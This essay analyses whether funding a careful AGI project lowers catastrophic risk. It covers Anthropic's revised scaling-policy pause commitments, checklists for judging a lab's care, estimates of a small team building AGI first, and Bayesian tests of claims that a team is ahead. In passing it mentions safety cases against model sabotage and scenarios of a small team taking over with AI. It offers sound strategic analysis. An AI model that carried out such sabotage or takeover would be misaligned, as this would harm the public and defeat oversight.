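| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
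| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

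The table doesn't cover a close race against a rival whose safety measures are weak or unknown, which is the case people usually have in mind when they argue for backing a careful project. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to.

The first promise requires clear evidence that nobody else is close, which is hard to get when companies keep their best models to themselves. If the lead is only a few months, the promise will soon expire anyway. The second promise is also easy to escape, because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there are five, and each has an independent 80% chance of providing such evidence, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

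Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The executive can be right under the relative rule, because a pause by Anthropic alone could raise the total risk if Anthropic is safer than whoever would take its place. But every leading company can reason this way, and each one that continues gives the others a reason to continue.

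The new policy's defenders say the old promise was never as firm as it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust, since Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to proceed when it would be dangerous. He reports that Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, argued for the change. Karnofsky thought specific commitments had been a mistake and preferred aspirational goals.

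GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment the company won't follow in practice. That is a fair defence of the new policy, but it doesn't help anyone who backed Anthropic because of the old one. Anthropic says it was able to put its existing safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. It withdrew the commitment before reaching the levels at which keeping it might have become very expensive, so outsiders never found out whether it would have done so.

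### Can an outsider measure care?

The safety gap is the difference between two probabilities that nobody can observe, so an outsider has to estimate it from things that careful projects do more often than careless ones.

Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, published a checklist for this purpose. Yudkowsky had written it in November 2017, after an AI researcher asked him what a good project would look like. He thought it would need:

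- a trustworthy chain of command with both legal and practical control of the AGI;
- the ability to keep its research within a trusted group;
- security strong enough to stop foreign intelligence agencies from stealing the code;
- a credible commitment to the common good;
- technical leaders who can devise new safety measures, and staff who expect the problem to be very hard and dangerous;
- enough resources to stay at least a year ahead of less cautious projects.

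At the time, he thought no project came close to meeting this standard. The checklist is therefore more useful for an absolute rule than a relative one, because if every project fails, a donor still has to work out which fails least badly. The last requirement can also conflict with the others. To get a year ahead, a project has to hire quickly and raise a lot of money, which makes it harder to keep secrets and gives more people a say in what it does.

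The researcher who resigned from OpenAI proposed eight principles for people who think they are in a race. Four concern the race itself. A developer should have a way to leave the race, keep accurate information about its rivals, weigh how bad a rival's victory would be against the dangers of racing, and seriously try alternatives. The Manhattan Project failed on these points once Germany was no longer a threat. Three others would limit a developer's power over everyone else. It should seek broad and legitimate authority for its decisions, impose large risks on other people only with overwhelming evidence of a net benefit, and avoid giving power to people who can't be held to account. The remaining principle is that a developer should notice when it can no longer live up to its principles.

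The researcher first suggested that the benefits might have to be ten times the harms. A commenter thought this would rule out nearly anything an honest AI developer might do. The researcher then proposed requiring about 95% confidence that an action was good on balance, after allowing for one's own bias. Another commenter questioned the demand for broad authority, because a large public may understand the problem less well than a small group of trusted, well-informed judges. Someone else thought it was more important to tell the public how capable the systems were and how the company decided they were safe.

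Outsiders can check some of this. Anthropic's policy requires regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, outside review. At least 200 employees receive the full reports, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns. But as GovAI notes, the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Anthropic also commissions a yearly review of whether it followed its procedures, but the review doesn't cover whether those procedures improved safety.

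A clean safety record can also be misleading. Under Anthropic's policy, a developer's first argument that its models won't commit dangerous sabotage may rest largely on what the models can't yet do. Limited capability is poor evidence of care because it would protect a careless company just as well. That protection will also disappear as models improve. Measuring any gap in care between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would also require equally thorough reviews of all three.

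Restraint is better evidence of care when the company has to give something up. Tallinn explained on Manifold that AI companies normally release a capable model as quickly as they can, to build up revenue and investment. Anthropic's delay of Mythos therefore counts in its favour.

But a company can also have commercial reasons to delay a model. Suppose a careful company would have delayed this one 90% of the time and a careless one 45% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so someone who had thought Anthropic equally likely to be careful or careless should now think it 67% likely to be careful.

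OpenAI's secret agreements with departing staff count against it. They discouraged people who had seen its safety work from criticising the company in public, which also made it harder to tell how careful OpenAI was.

### Lower standards or higher ones?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened constraints that helped to set them apart, partly because of competition. OpenAI gave up its freedom from investors, and Anthropic gave up its promise to hold back regardless of what its rivals did. One would expect this if careful projects gradually become like their competitors, since both need the same researchers, computing power and customers, and precautions make these harder to get.

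Anthropic has still taken precautions. In May 2025, it introduced stronger protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. Tallinn called the Mythos delay the first serious counterexample to his view that AI companies can't regulate themselves. He hoped it would also ease the pressure on other companies to release everything as quickly as possible.

That hope is part of a wider reply to the objection, which is that a careful project may raise standards elsewhere even if it loses some of its own caution. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top" and assessed its own attempt when it announced its new policy. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of its first scaling policy. Some companies also built similar filters against requests for help with biological weapons. California, New York and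 the European Union now require leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic thinks the voluntary policies helped to shape those rules.

The timing fits Anthropic's account, but its rivals might have done some of this anyway. The researcher who resigned from OpenAI says the first draft of the company's own policy did not say whether it would release a system that it knew posed a critical risk. He and several colleagues argued for a promise not to release such a system unless OpenAI could reduce the risk, and OpenAI added one. Anthropic's example may have encouraged OpenAI to write a policy, but OpenAI's own staff improved it. Many or all of those who spoke up have since left.

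Anthropic admits that other parts of the plan failed. It had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous level of capability, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act together. But its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had reached that level. For example, models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they were dangerous. By the time slower laboratory studies were finished, more powerful models were available. Meanwhile, the American government became more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

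Companies that copied Anthropic's first policy may also follow it in weakening their commitments. GovAI worries that others will use the new version of the policy as an excuse to do so. Higher written standards have also not led to much spending on safety. Tallinn estimated in 2026 that the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and less than $1 billion on AI safety, though he noted that the second figure depends on what counts as safety.

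These effects on rivals can matter more than the project's own caution. Suppose a project has a 25% chance of being first and is 10 percentage points safer than the rivals it displaces. That adds 2.5 points to the overall chance of a safe outcome. A rival is still first 75% of the time, so if the project's example also makes the remaining rivals 2 points safer, the total gain is 4 points. If its presence makes them 2 points less safe, the gain is only 1 point. Now suppose competition shrinks the safety gap from 10 points to 4. The project then adds 2.5 points if it makes its rivals 2 points safer, but lowers the overall chance of a safe outcome by half a point if it makes them race harder and become 2 points less safe.

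The history of these companies is better evidence that the gap in carefulness can shrink than of its current size. The best evidence that founding Anthropic helped is its influence on its rivals' written policies. But the more those rivals catch up, the less reason a new donor or employee has to choose Anthropic over them.

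## How unlikely is it that a small team is ahead?

A small team can escape some of the pressures that led OpenAI and Anthropic to loosen their constraints, since it needs less money and has fewer customers. But when a team hopes to do good by building AGI first, its care matters only if it can beat its competitors. People have argued about a small team's chances since at least 2010, and their estimates have differed by a factor of more than 100,000.

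### One in a billion

The lowest estimate came from the LessWrong user multifoliaterose, who put Yudkowsky's chance of playing a critical role in a successful Friendly AI project below one in a billion. Yudkowsky objected to the number. In *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010), multifoliaterose argued more generally that nobody, however talented, has good reason to think they are the most important person in history until they have visibly changed humanity's fate.

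One commenter asked where such a small number came from and split it into three factors: the chance that anyone ever creates Friendly AI, the chance that the Singularity Institute contributes if someone does, and the chance that Yudkowsky contributes if the Institute does. The last was close to 1 because Yudkowsky was already the Institute's main researcher, so nearly all of the improbability had to come from the other two.

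Another commenter worked backwards from the critic's number. This commenter thought there was an 80% chance that somebody would build AGI fairly soon, but was willing to go as low as 1%. The commenter then imagined ten critical roles, which go at random to people qualified to work on Friendly AI. If there are N such people,

0.01 × 10 / N = 10⁻⁹, so N = 10⁸

The critic's number would therefore be right only if 100 million people were as well qualified as Yudkowsky. The commenter counted only 3.3 million people in all computer and mathematical occupations, and guessed that at most one in a hundred of them had heard of Friendly AI.

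The critic replied that this calculation assumed Friendly AI would come before the unfriendly kind. The critic also thought that research talent varies enormously, and that some people in pure mathematics are many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more productive than others. The Institute's researchers were probably not near the top, because very few people were thinking about Friendly AI and there was little reason to expect them to be the most talented.

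The point about Friendly AI coming first is correct and lowers the estimate. The point about talent lowers it less than it seems to. Suppose the best 1% of candidates will fill 99% of the critical roles. Someone in the top 1% then has 99 times the average chance of filling one, and someone in the other 99% has about a hundredth of the average. Yudkowsky's expected chance is still the average if an outsider can't tell which group he is in. Talent lowers the estimate only if there is evidence that he isn't near the top. Considering talent may also enlarge the pool of candidates, because better researchers could take up the subject later.

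The table repeats the calculation with these corrections and an assumed 10% chance that Friendly AI comes first. The last row counts all 3.3 million people as candidates.

| Someone builds AGI fairly soon | Friendly AI comes first | Candidates for the ten roles | Yudkowsky's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Assumed | 33,000 | 1 in 4,100 |
| 1% | Assumed | 33,000 | 3 in a million |
| 1% | 10% | 33,000 | 3 in 10 million |
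| 1% | 10% | 3.3 million | 3 in a billion |

So one can get close to the critic's number only by choosing a very pessimistic value for every factor, and nobody in the discussion gave a reason to do that.

Another commenter offered a rough but more hopeful estimate, giving a 10% chance that AGI is easy enough for the world to build within a few decades, a 1% chance that a team of "supergeniuses" could then build the Friendly kind first, and a 10% chance that Yudkowsky would succeed in assembling such a team. These multiply to 1 in 10,000. The commenter added that even a sceptic whose preferred model gave one in a billion would have to allow some chance that the more hopeful model was right. If that chance is 10%, the hopeful model alone contributes 1 in 100,000. To stay at one in a billion, the sceptic would have to give the hopeful model a chance of less than 1 in 100,000.

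This is a good argument against extreme confidence, but it doesn't justify the hopeful model's numbers. Anyone can invent a model in which a team does well, and the claim that it has a 10% chance of being right needs support like any other.

The commenter who worked backwards also thought that people can't disagree about a probability by more than a couple of orders of magnitude unless someone lacks crucial information or has made a mistake. The critic agreed, but the rule seems too strict for this kind of estimate. Two people who differ tenfold on each of four factors will differ 10,000-fold overall, even if neither has made an obvious mistake.

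They could also disagree about what a "critical role" is. A comment on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* quotes an account in which Shane Legg first heard about AGI in a 2000 talk by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who invested. He may therefore have had a large effect on who builds AGI without the Institute building anything. That wouldn't count as success in his own project and may have done harm, but an estimate based on only one route to influence can leave out effects this large.

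In 2014 multifoliaterose added a note to the essay, regretting its negative tone and saying that its criticisms no longer applied to MIRI. A similar note on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), an earlier post by the same critic, says that the post relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the Institute.

### Choosing what to compare a team with

One commenter on *The Importance of Self-Doubt* pointed out that most of the claims behind Yudkowsky's sense of importance were about the world. If the world is in danger and Friendly AI would save it, then even a small contribution to Friendly AI is very important. The only claim about Yudkowsky himself was that his work contributed, and the commenter thought Yudkowsky was overconfident about that, though less so than the post suggested.

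The same distinction came up in 2012, after Karnofsky's review of the Institute. A LessWrong commenter called it an extraordinary claim that the Institute was exceptionally good at using money to reduce the risk of human extinction, and said the claim needed extraordinary evidence.

Yudkowsky replied that a claim isn't improbable just because it has large consequences. Global warming has large consequences, but standard physics predicts that carbon dioxide traps heat, so the claim that emissions warm the planet starts out probable. He also warned against "reference class tennis", in which people pick whichever class gives the answer they want. Someone who wants to dismiss global warming can call it an "apocalyptic belief" and point out that most apocalyptic beliefs have been false. Yudkowsky suggested asking instead which well-supported belief would have to be wrong if the claim were true.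 He couldn't see any that would have to be wrong for the Institute to gather a group of first-rate mathematicians and solve the Friendly AI problem.

The commenter answered that the prior was low because the claim is false for most organisations, whatever its consequences. Yudkowsky then asked why anyone would compare the Institute with charities that weren't trying to reduce such risks.

They were partly discussing different claims. If only five organisations were working on AI risk in 2012, one of them had to be the best place for a donation to reduce that risk, and a prior of 1 in 5 for the Institute would have been fair. But a team that expects to build AGI first is competing with every AI team in the world. Yudkowsky's test doesn't help much with that claim, because an outcome can be very unlikely even if no scientific belief has to be wrong for it to happen. For example, a particular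 lottery ticket is very unlikely to win because there are so many others.

Another commenter gave a separate reason for doubt, which is that such a team can't learn from trial and error. A clinic that treats older, obese patients with a 10% chance of a heart attack over ten years can see whether its own patients have fewer. If a team of mathematicians claimed to have cut the risk from AI over ten years from 1% to 0.8%, nobody could check. The commenter also thought the Institute's plan needed too many things to be true:

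1. AI becomes dangerous.
2. It can improve itself explosively.
3. A friendly design exists.
4. Someone can prove that the design is friendly.
5. The team finds the proof.
6. The team persuades engineers to build the design before anyone else builds a rival.

If each step has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the whole plan has a 1.6% chance. A plan with several independent ways to succeed would have a higher chance.

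In a later exchange, Yudkowsky complained that the rules people used to predict his failure would also have ruled out Apple and Google. His opponent replied that startup statistics, the founders' experience and the opinions of leading venture capitalists would have given Apple a medium chance of doing fairly well and perhaps a 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 chance of enormous success. He added that Google's founders committed fully only once they had a commercially valuable algorithm, and that Yudkowsky had picked both companies after they succeeded.

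A prior of 1 in 1,000 that a very promising startup will become an enormous commercial success is much higher than one in a billion. But that kind of success is also much easier than beating the whole world to AGI, because many companies can become very large and only one can be first.

A team's own forecasts form another reference class. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* describes Yudkowsky's forecast in 2000 that he and his colleagues at the Institute would create friendly AI, and quotes his estimate that 2006 was the most optimistic date for his project, Elisson. An outsider who hears a small team predict its own victory should know how such predictions have turned out, though one missed forecast doesn't prove much, especially when the forecaster called the date optimistic.

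### What the large labs have

In 2022 Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, argued that a nine-person team taking over the world with AI looked even more "improbable and crazy" than when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it in 2008. A LessWrong user who disagreed thought OpenAI had about 30 employees when it released its early language model GPT-2, and perhaps 60 when it released the larger GPT-3. Training a leading model cost around $10 million at the time, and the user expected nine smart people could build one within a year or two.

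Christiano thought that fewer than ten people had made GPT-2 and possibly GPT-3, but that neither model was close to taking over the world and newer projects needed more people. He thought most of the work now went into engineering, labs differed mainly in how much they were willing to spend, and clever ideas mattered less and less.

Ten months later, someone counted about 290 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4. The user who had defended small teams accepted this as evidence for Christiano's view. By then the user had become less confident in small teams generally, but still expected many small groups to be less than a year behind the leaders.

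The gap in money has grown since then. The $131 billion Anthropic has on hand would pay for 13,100 training runs at the 2022 price. Computing power may also become more expensive. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes an AI newsletter, summarises an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that demand from AI could raise its price tenfold or more in the coming years. After a tenfold rise, a team with $10 million could buy only a tenth as much computing power, while a lab that already owned its chips or had fixed its prices in advance would lose much less.

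Large labs can also use their best models before anyone else can. A small team that rents a lab's public model is using something the lab has already had for weeks or months. If the lab's internal model is much better at AI research, its lead may grow even while everyone looks close together judging by the public models.

A small team that puts safety first would need to overcome the labs' advantage in resources while also taking a slower route. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a participant explaining MIRI's approach said that the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". A team that thought about safety from the beginning would build a very different system.

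### What one engineer can do with AI agents

AI agents are the best new reason to take small teams seriously. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running and building JavaScript programs, into Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the translation took 11 days with one engineer supervising. By Sumner's account, Anthropic's coding tool switched to the new version in June 2026 and "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) looked inside his copy of that tool and found convincing evidence that it was running the new version.

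That was once work for a large team, so the number of people on a project is now a weaker guide to what it can do. But Sumner wasn't on a small independent team, because Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025. He did much of the rewrite with a version of Claude Fable 5 that the company hadn't released. Gergely adds in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the model was later unavailable for a time because of American export controls. A small team that depends on someone else's model can suddenly lose access to it.

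The task also suited an AI agent because an agent translating a program can compare the new version with the old one and fix any differences. A team designing an AGI can't check its work this way, because nobody has a working AGI to compare it with.

Most importantly, agents help large labs as well as small teams. If they make every engineer ten times as productive, a team of ten can do the work of 100, and a lab with 1,000 engineers can do the work of 10,000. The small team catches up only if large labs have trouble using the extra labour. Agents also need computing power, so labs may be able to use their extra money to get more labour too. When the LessWrong user argued in 2022 that exclusive access to a better coding model might make a team three to five times as productive, Christiano replied that companies were selling such models to everyone. If a lab did keep one to itself, that lab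 would benefit rather than a small team.

### Could a new idea beat a large budget?

A small team needs fewer engineers and chips if it knows something its rivals don't. In a 2021 discussion, Christiano, Ngo and colleagues tried to work out how often that happens.

Christiano held that small ideas rarely have a large effect without much further work. More people also look for them when the rewards are large. The Wright brothers built the first working aeroplane, but in his view it wasn't very useful until others had greatly improved it, which is partly why so few people were trying to build one. If he is right, many famous successes by small teams come from fields that large companies had little reason to enter, and AI is no longer such a field.

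Yudkowsky agreed that important inventions often take a lot of work. But he thought some take only 20 or 200 people, and that a group of core researchers often stops working well once it has more than about 50 members. If he is right, hiring another thousand people may help a lab with its engineering without helping it find a missing idea any sooner.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI doubted that the history of other inventions was relevant. How hard it is to build a mind depends on how minds work, and he thought we could learn almost nothing about that from the first steam engine or the first telescope. He compared relying on that history to worrying that a bookshop won't have your book because most shops don't sell books.

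The safety researcher Rohin Shah thought such history could still help. If, in many different fields, new facts rarely lead to an immediate large effect, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows it. He started from a probability of about 5% and saw nothing about AI that should move him far from it. He might have changed his mind if he had thought general intelligence differed in kind from what today's neural networks do, as nuclear fission differs from burning gunpowder.

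Shah's 5% was for a sudden jump in what AI can do, which is broader than a small team winning because a large lab could also make the discovery behind the jump. Even if a small team has the idea first, a large lab may be the first to make it work.

### A brain in a box in a basement

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) makes the most detailed recent case for a small team. Byrnes thinks general intelligence is indeed a different kind of thing, and he expects a small group to build superintelligence suddenly and with modest equipment, a scenario he calls a "brain in a box in a basement". He doesn't believe that large language models, the kind of AI that the leading companies sell, will ever reach superintelligence. He expects someone to find a different learning method, similar to the one in the human brain.

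Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The instructions for building it fit into a fairly small genome, and the design changed little in the short time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found. The cortex, the outer part of the brain, has about 100 million similar units, and scientists have dozens of conflicting theories about how they work.

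He draws two conclusions that would help a small team:

- Training a human-level AI might take only one gaming graphics card, or about a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used to train GPT-4.
- Once the new method is doing anything impressive, superintelligence might be only 0 to 30 person-years of work away. By comparison, the authors of the AI 2027 scenario imagine millions of person-years.

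A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that renting enough computing power to match what a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. At the 2025 price, the training run that Byrnes imagines would cost around $13,000.

Byrnes bases the second estimate on how the new method would learn. A language model gets most of its ability by imitating what people have written, so it becomes useful long before it could surpass them, but an AI that works everything out for itself would look useless for a long time. He compares such an AI to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it.

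If the idea is so simple and valuable, one would expect someone to have found it already. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely depend on a sudden breakthrough that people could have made years earlier. His exceptions include Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. An answer can also be simple but very hard to find. Byrnes mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize.

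One critic replied that a weak version of the new method would come first, and that researchers would run it on large clusters and combine it with language models. A lab with a lot of computing power could then automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Chess and Go programs took many years to improve from the level of good amateurs to that of the best players. By the critic's estimate, even AlphaZero's method needed 30 to 300 times more computation to get from skilled to strongly superhuman play. A company that has been using one card could easily get that much more computation, but a company already using every chip it can get would find it difficult.

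In another reply, a commenter gave about a 3% chance to a strict version of the scenario, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI. The estimate assumes that nobody is deliberately holding back. The commenter wasn't sure of the number and would have raised it slightly out of respect for people who disagreed.

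The same commenter saw the enormous investment in AI as evidence against the basement scenario, with a likelihood ratio of about 2 to 1, which would lower a 50% probability to 33%. The commenter was more open to sudden progress in general, and gave a 10% chance of a jump worth at least two years of normal progress before AI could fully automate AI research. If small teams would make a third of such discoveries, the chance of a small team making such a jump is also about 3%.

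Events since 2025 count somewhat against Byrnes. He expected language models to keep helping researchers roughly as search engines and programming tools do. A model that lets one engineer rewrite half a million lines of code in 11 days already helps much more than that. The better language models get at research, the more likely a large lab is to either reach AGI with them or use them to find the new method first. In a July 2026 note, Byrnes still held that language models improve slowly and steadily because of their need for data and computing power, which the brain-like AI he expects wouldn't share.

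Byrnes's view isn't a good reason to fund a small AGI project. He thinks that inventing the new method is "part of the problem", because nobody knows how to make such an AI safe. He also expects that once the method is known, tens of thousands of people and groups could use it. A small team would then have many more competitors to beat.

### A range for today

All these estimates are about the chance that *some* small team is first. A donor has to choose a particular one. Before looking at evidence specific to that team, the donor should divide the chance by the number of teams that look equally promising:

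prior for one team = chance that some small team is first / number of comparable teams

Nobody knows either number, so the table tries several.

| Assumption | Some small team is first | Comparable teams | Prior for one team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power nearly always decides the race | 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| The strict basement scenario is the only way for a small team to win | 3% | 1,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
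| New ideas matter more, and few teams are looking for them | 10% | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Byrnes has an even chance of being right, and many teams try his approach | 50% | 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

A reasonable range for a small team's chance of being first is therefore about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. Even the bottom of that range is a thousand times the critic's one in a billion, though the critic was estimating the chance of being first with an AI that is also Friendly. If a winning team has a 10% chance of a safe outcome, the small team's chance of being first with a safe AGI is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million.

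The range should be lower for a team that accepts long delays for safety. In the example based on the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, a newcomer that took every precaution won about 4% of the time against two rivals, compared with 33% if all three had equal chances. A handicap of that size would reduce a 1 in 33,000 chance to about 1 in 270,000.

The chances of a team that plans to grow need a separate calculation, since DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all started small. Suppose those three came from a pool of 3,000 similar startups, and each now has a 1 in 4 chance of being first. A new startup with the same prospects would have a 1 in 4,000 chance. That is near the top of the range, but today's startups face much richer competitors than those three did.

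The number of comparable teams matters as much as anything else in the calculation, and donors can easily get it wrong. A team working on an unusual idea competes with teams that have completely different ideas, and others may be working on the same idea in secret. A donor who has met only that one team may wrongly think it has no competitors.

A limit on large training runs could raise the chance that a small team wins. The LessWrong user who defended small teams in 2022 expected that if the big labs stopped, teams of five or ten people would soon become nearly as dangerous. The 3% estimate doesn't cover this case, because it applies only if nobody is holding back. A careful team would presumably respect the limit, so the small team with the best chance of winning might be one that ignored it.

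## What evidence should persuade an outsider that a small team is ahead?

Before anyone looks at the evidence for a particular small team, its chance of being first is somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. Evidence can raise that chance substantially. In the speech recognition example, a product with a likelihood ratio of 50 raised a team's chance from 1 in 1,000 to about 5%.

Now suppose the same team produces a second, independent result that is 100 times likelier if it is ahead. The odds become 5,000 to 999, or about 5 to 1, and the probability is 83%. (This treats the team that is ahead now as the one that will be first, which is generous, because a rival may overtake it.)

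The same two results do much less for a team that starts lower:

| Prior | After the first result | After both results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.8% | 83% |
| 1 in 33,000 | 0.15% | 13% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.005% | 0.5% |

A donor who has seen only the first result can pay for another test before deciding whether to fund the team. Suppose every team that is ahead would pass that test and 1% of the others would. Among teams with a 4.8% chance of being ahead after the first result, about 6% will pass, and five out of six of those will be ahead. A test usually costs far less than an AGI project, so a 5% chance that a team is ahead can be a good reason to pay for a test.

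### False alarms

The rate of false positives limits how strongly a demonstration can support the claim that a team is ahead. If 2% of teams that aren't ahead would produce an equally convincing demonstration through luck, error or fraud, the likelihood ratio is at most 1 / 0.02 = 50, because a team that is ahead can't be more than 100% likely to produce one. A more spectacular demonstration raises this limit only if teams that aren't ahead are less likely to match it.

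Suppose 200 teams claim to be ahead. At a rate of 2%, about four will have a misleading demonstration. With a prior of 1 in 1,000 each, the expected number of teams that really are ahead is 0.2. So about 0.2 of every 4.2 convincing demonstrations are genuine, the same 4.8% as before. An outsider who sees one of the four misleading demonstrations, and never hears about the teams with nothing to show, may find it hard to believe that it is a false alarm.

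Teams can also mislead people by choosing which results to show. Suppose a mediocre system has a 5% chance of an outstanding result on any one attempt. If a team makes one attempt and reports it, an outstanding result can have a likelihood ratio of up to 20. If the team makes 20 attempts and reports only the best, even a mediocre system has a 64% chance of producing an outstanding result, so the ratio is at most 1.6.

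The 83% figure also depends on the two results being independent, which they probably aren't if the same team controls both. A program that has already seen the test questions will do well on every test that uses them, and a team that fakes one result can fake another. Suppose half of the teams whose first demonstration was misleading would produce a misleading second one. The second result then has a ratio of at most 2 instead of 100, so the team's chance of being ahead is at most 9% instead of 83%. The second test is better evidence if someone else runs it with new questions.

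### When strong evidence is ordinary

Very large updates happen all the time. In *Strong evidence is common*, Mark Xu gives the example of telling someone his name. The chance that a stranger's name is Mark Xu is at most about one in a million, but he thinks most people, once told, would bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence shows that name. His statement therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 20 million. Xu also warns that people who work through Bayes' rule explicitly may drift towards middling probabilities.

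If Xu is right, a prior of one in a million doesn't make a small team's case hopeless. But his example is a person stating their name, and people seldom gain anything by giving a false one. In *Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of Xu's essay, someone asks the narrator whether he is evil, and he says no. The listener started with odds of 10 to 1 that he wasn't evil, and still wouldn't bet at 20 to 1 that he never deliberately hurts people. His answer shifted the odds by a factor of less than 2, because an evil person would also have said no.

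A team's announcement that it is close to AGI is weak evidence that it is ahead, because a team that isn't ahead may also gain investors by making one. If 90% of teams that are ahead would make such an announcement and 30% of other teams would too, the announcement multiplies the odds that a team is ahead by 3. That raises a chance of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 330.

In a discussion of Xu's essay, Marcello Herreshoff pointed out another limit. If 1 in 1,000 people carry a perfect forgery of someone else's driving licence, looking at licences can never make you more than 99.9% sure of a person's name. He thought huge ratios were common when evidence makes an improbable idea worth considering, and much rarer when it makes a plausible idea nearly certain.

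The limit can be much lower than 99.9% for an AI team. Suppose for every small team that is ahead, three others secretly pass the outsider's questions to a large lab's model and get equally good answers. However many questions the outsider asks, the answers alone can't raise the probability that a team is ahead above 25%. The outsider needs a different kind of check, such as disconnecting the team's computer from the internet.

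A good record may also be weaker evidence than it appears. Xu suggested that a stock market trader might easily find enough evidence to be 50% sure of being in the top 1%. He put the necessary likelihood ratio at 200, though by Bayes' rule 99 is enough. Satvik Beri, who works in data science, replied that a hedge fund manager's results over five years barely predict the following year's. Beri also thought people become overconfident by adding up many small pieces of evidence without accounting for overlap. For example, ten investors who all saw the same demonstration should not be counted as ten independent pieces of evidence.

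### What Karnofsky asked for

In 2011 Karnofsky told the Singularity Institute's staff that he saw little in their record that was impressive, by which he meant something many people had tried and few had managed. He mentioned patents, publications and commercially viable inventions. The Institute's publications were in philosophy, and he doubted they were relevant.

Karnofsky didn't think a team needed patents or products to build safe AGI, but he expected a team with rare insight to produce some along the way. Trying to produce them would also give the team something besides its own intuitions to judge its work by.

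The staff agreed that they needed to prove themselves. They were trying to publish in academic journals, and they hoped to set up a panel of experts to interpret the research on subjects such as nutrition, partly to show that they were good at making sense of things. They also explained that they had often changed direction. Yudkowsky, for example, had stopped work on Flare, a programming language that might have impressed people, when he decided that it solved the wrong problem. Karnofsky accepted the explanation but said that, as an outsider, he would still wait for the achievements, and the staff called that fair.

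Bayes' rule supports him, although the lack of a product was only weak evidence against the team. In the speech recognition example, half of the teams that are ahead have no product, compared with 99% of the others. Lacking a product therefore roughly halves a team's odds of being ahead (0.50 / 0.99), from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,000. An outsider has no reason to think a team with no product is ahead, although it could be.

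In the conversation published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Tallinn objected to asking the Institute for products. He said he cared about the final result, not commercial by-products, and compared the request to insisting that a cure for a fatal disease also be useful for something else. He agreed that selling products made sense for a commercial AGI startup.

The analogy would work better if people could test an AGI the way they test a cure. Doctors can try a drug on a few patients before anyone relies on it, but a team that expects its first AGI to settle everything can't offer such a trial. An outsider has to judge the team by whatever else it can do. By-products mattered to Karnofsky because he was trying to find out whether the team would succeed, though they wouldn't matter to someone who already knew that it would.

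He told Tallinn that he was "struggling for a way to evaluate" the team. Tallinn answered that he had been programming for most of his life and could vouch that its members were very intelligent and immersed in the right problems. That was useful to know, but the same must have been true of many people who would never build AGI. Tallinn also quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as the lead AGI developer at Google, telling other developers to listen to Yudkowsky. Looks worked for a possible rival and had no obvious reason to flatter the Institute. But he was endorsing Yudkowsky's ideas, and being right about a danger doesn't show that someone can build the safe alternative.

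When Karnofsky came back to endorsements in 2012, people had pointed him to Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as impressive supporters of the Institute. He couldn't find a public statement in which either man agreed with its specific views, and from their talks he thought they probably disagreed. Clear statements of agreement from them would have changed his mind somewhat.

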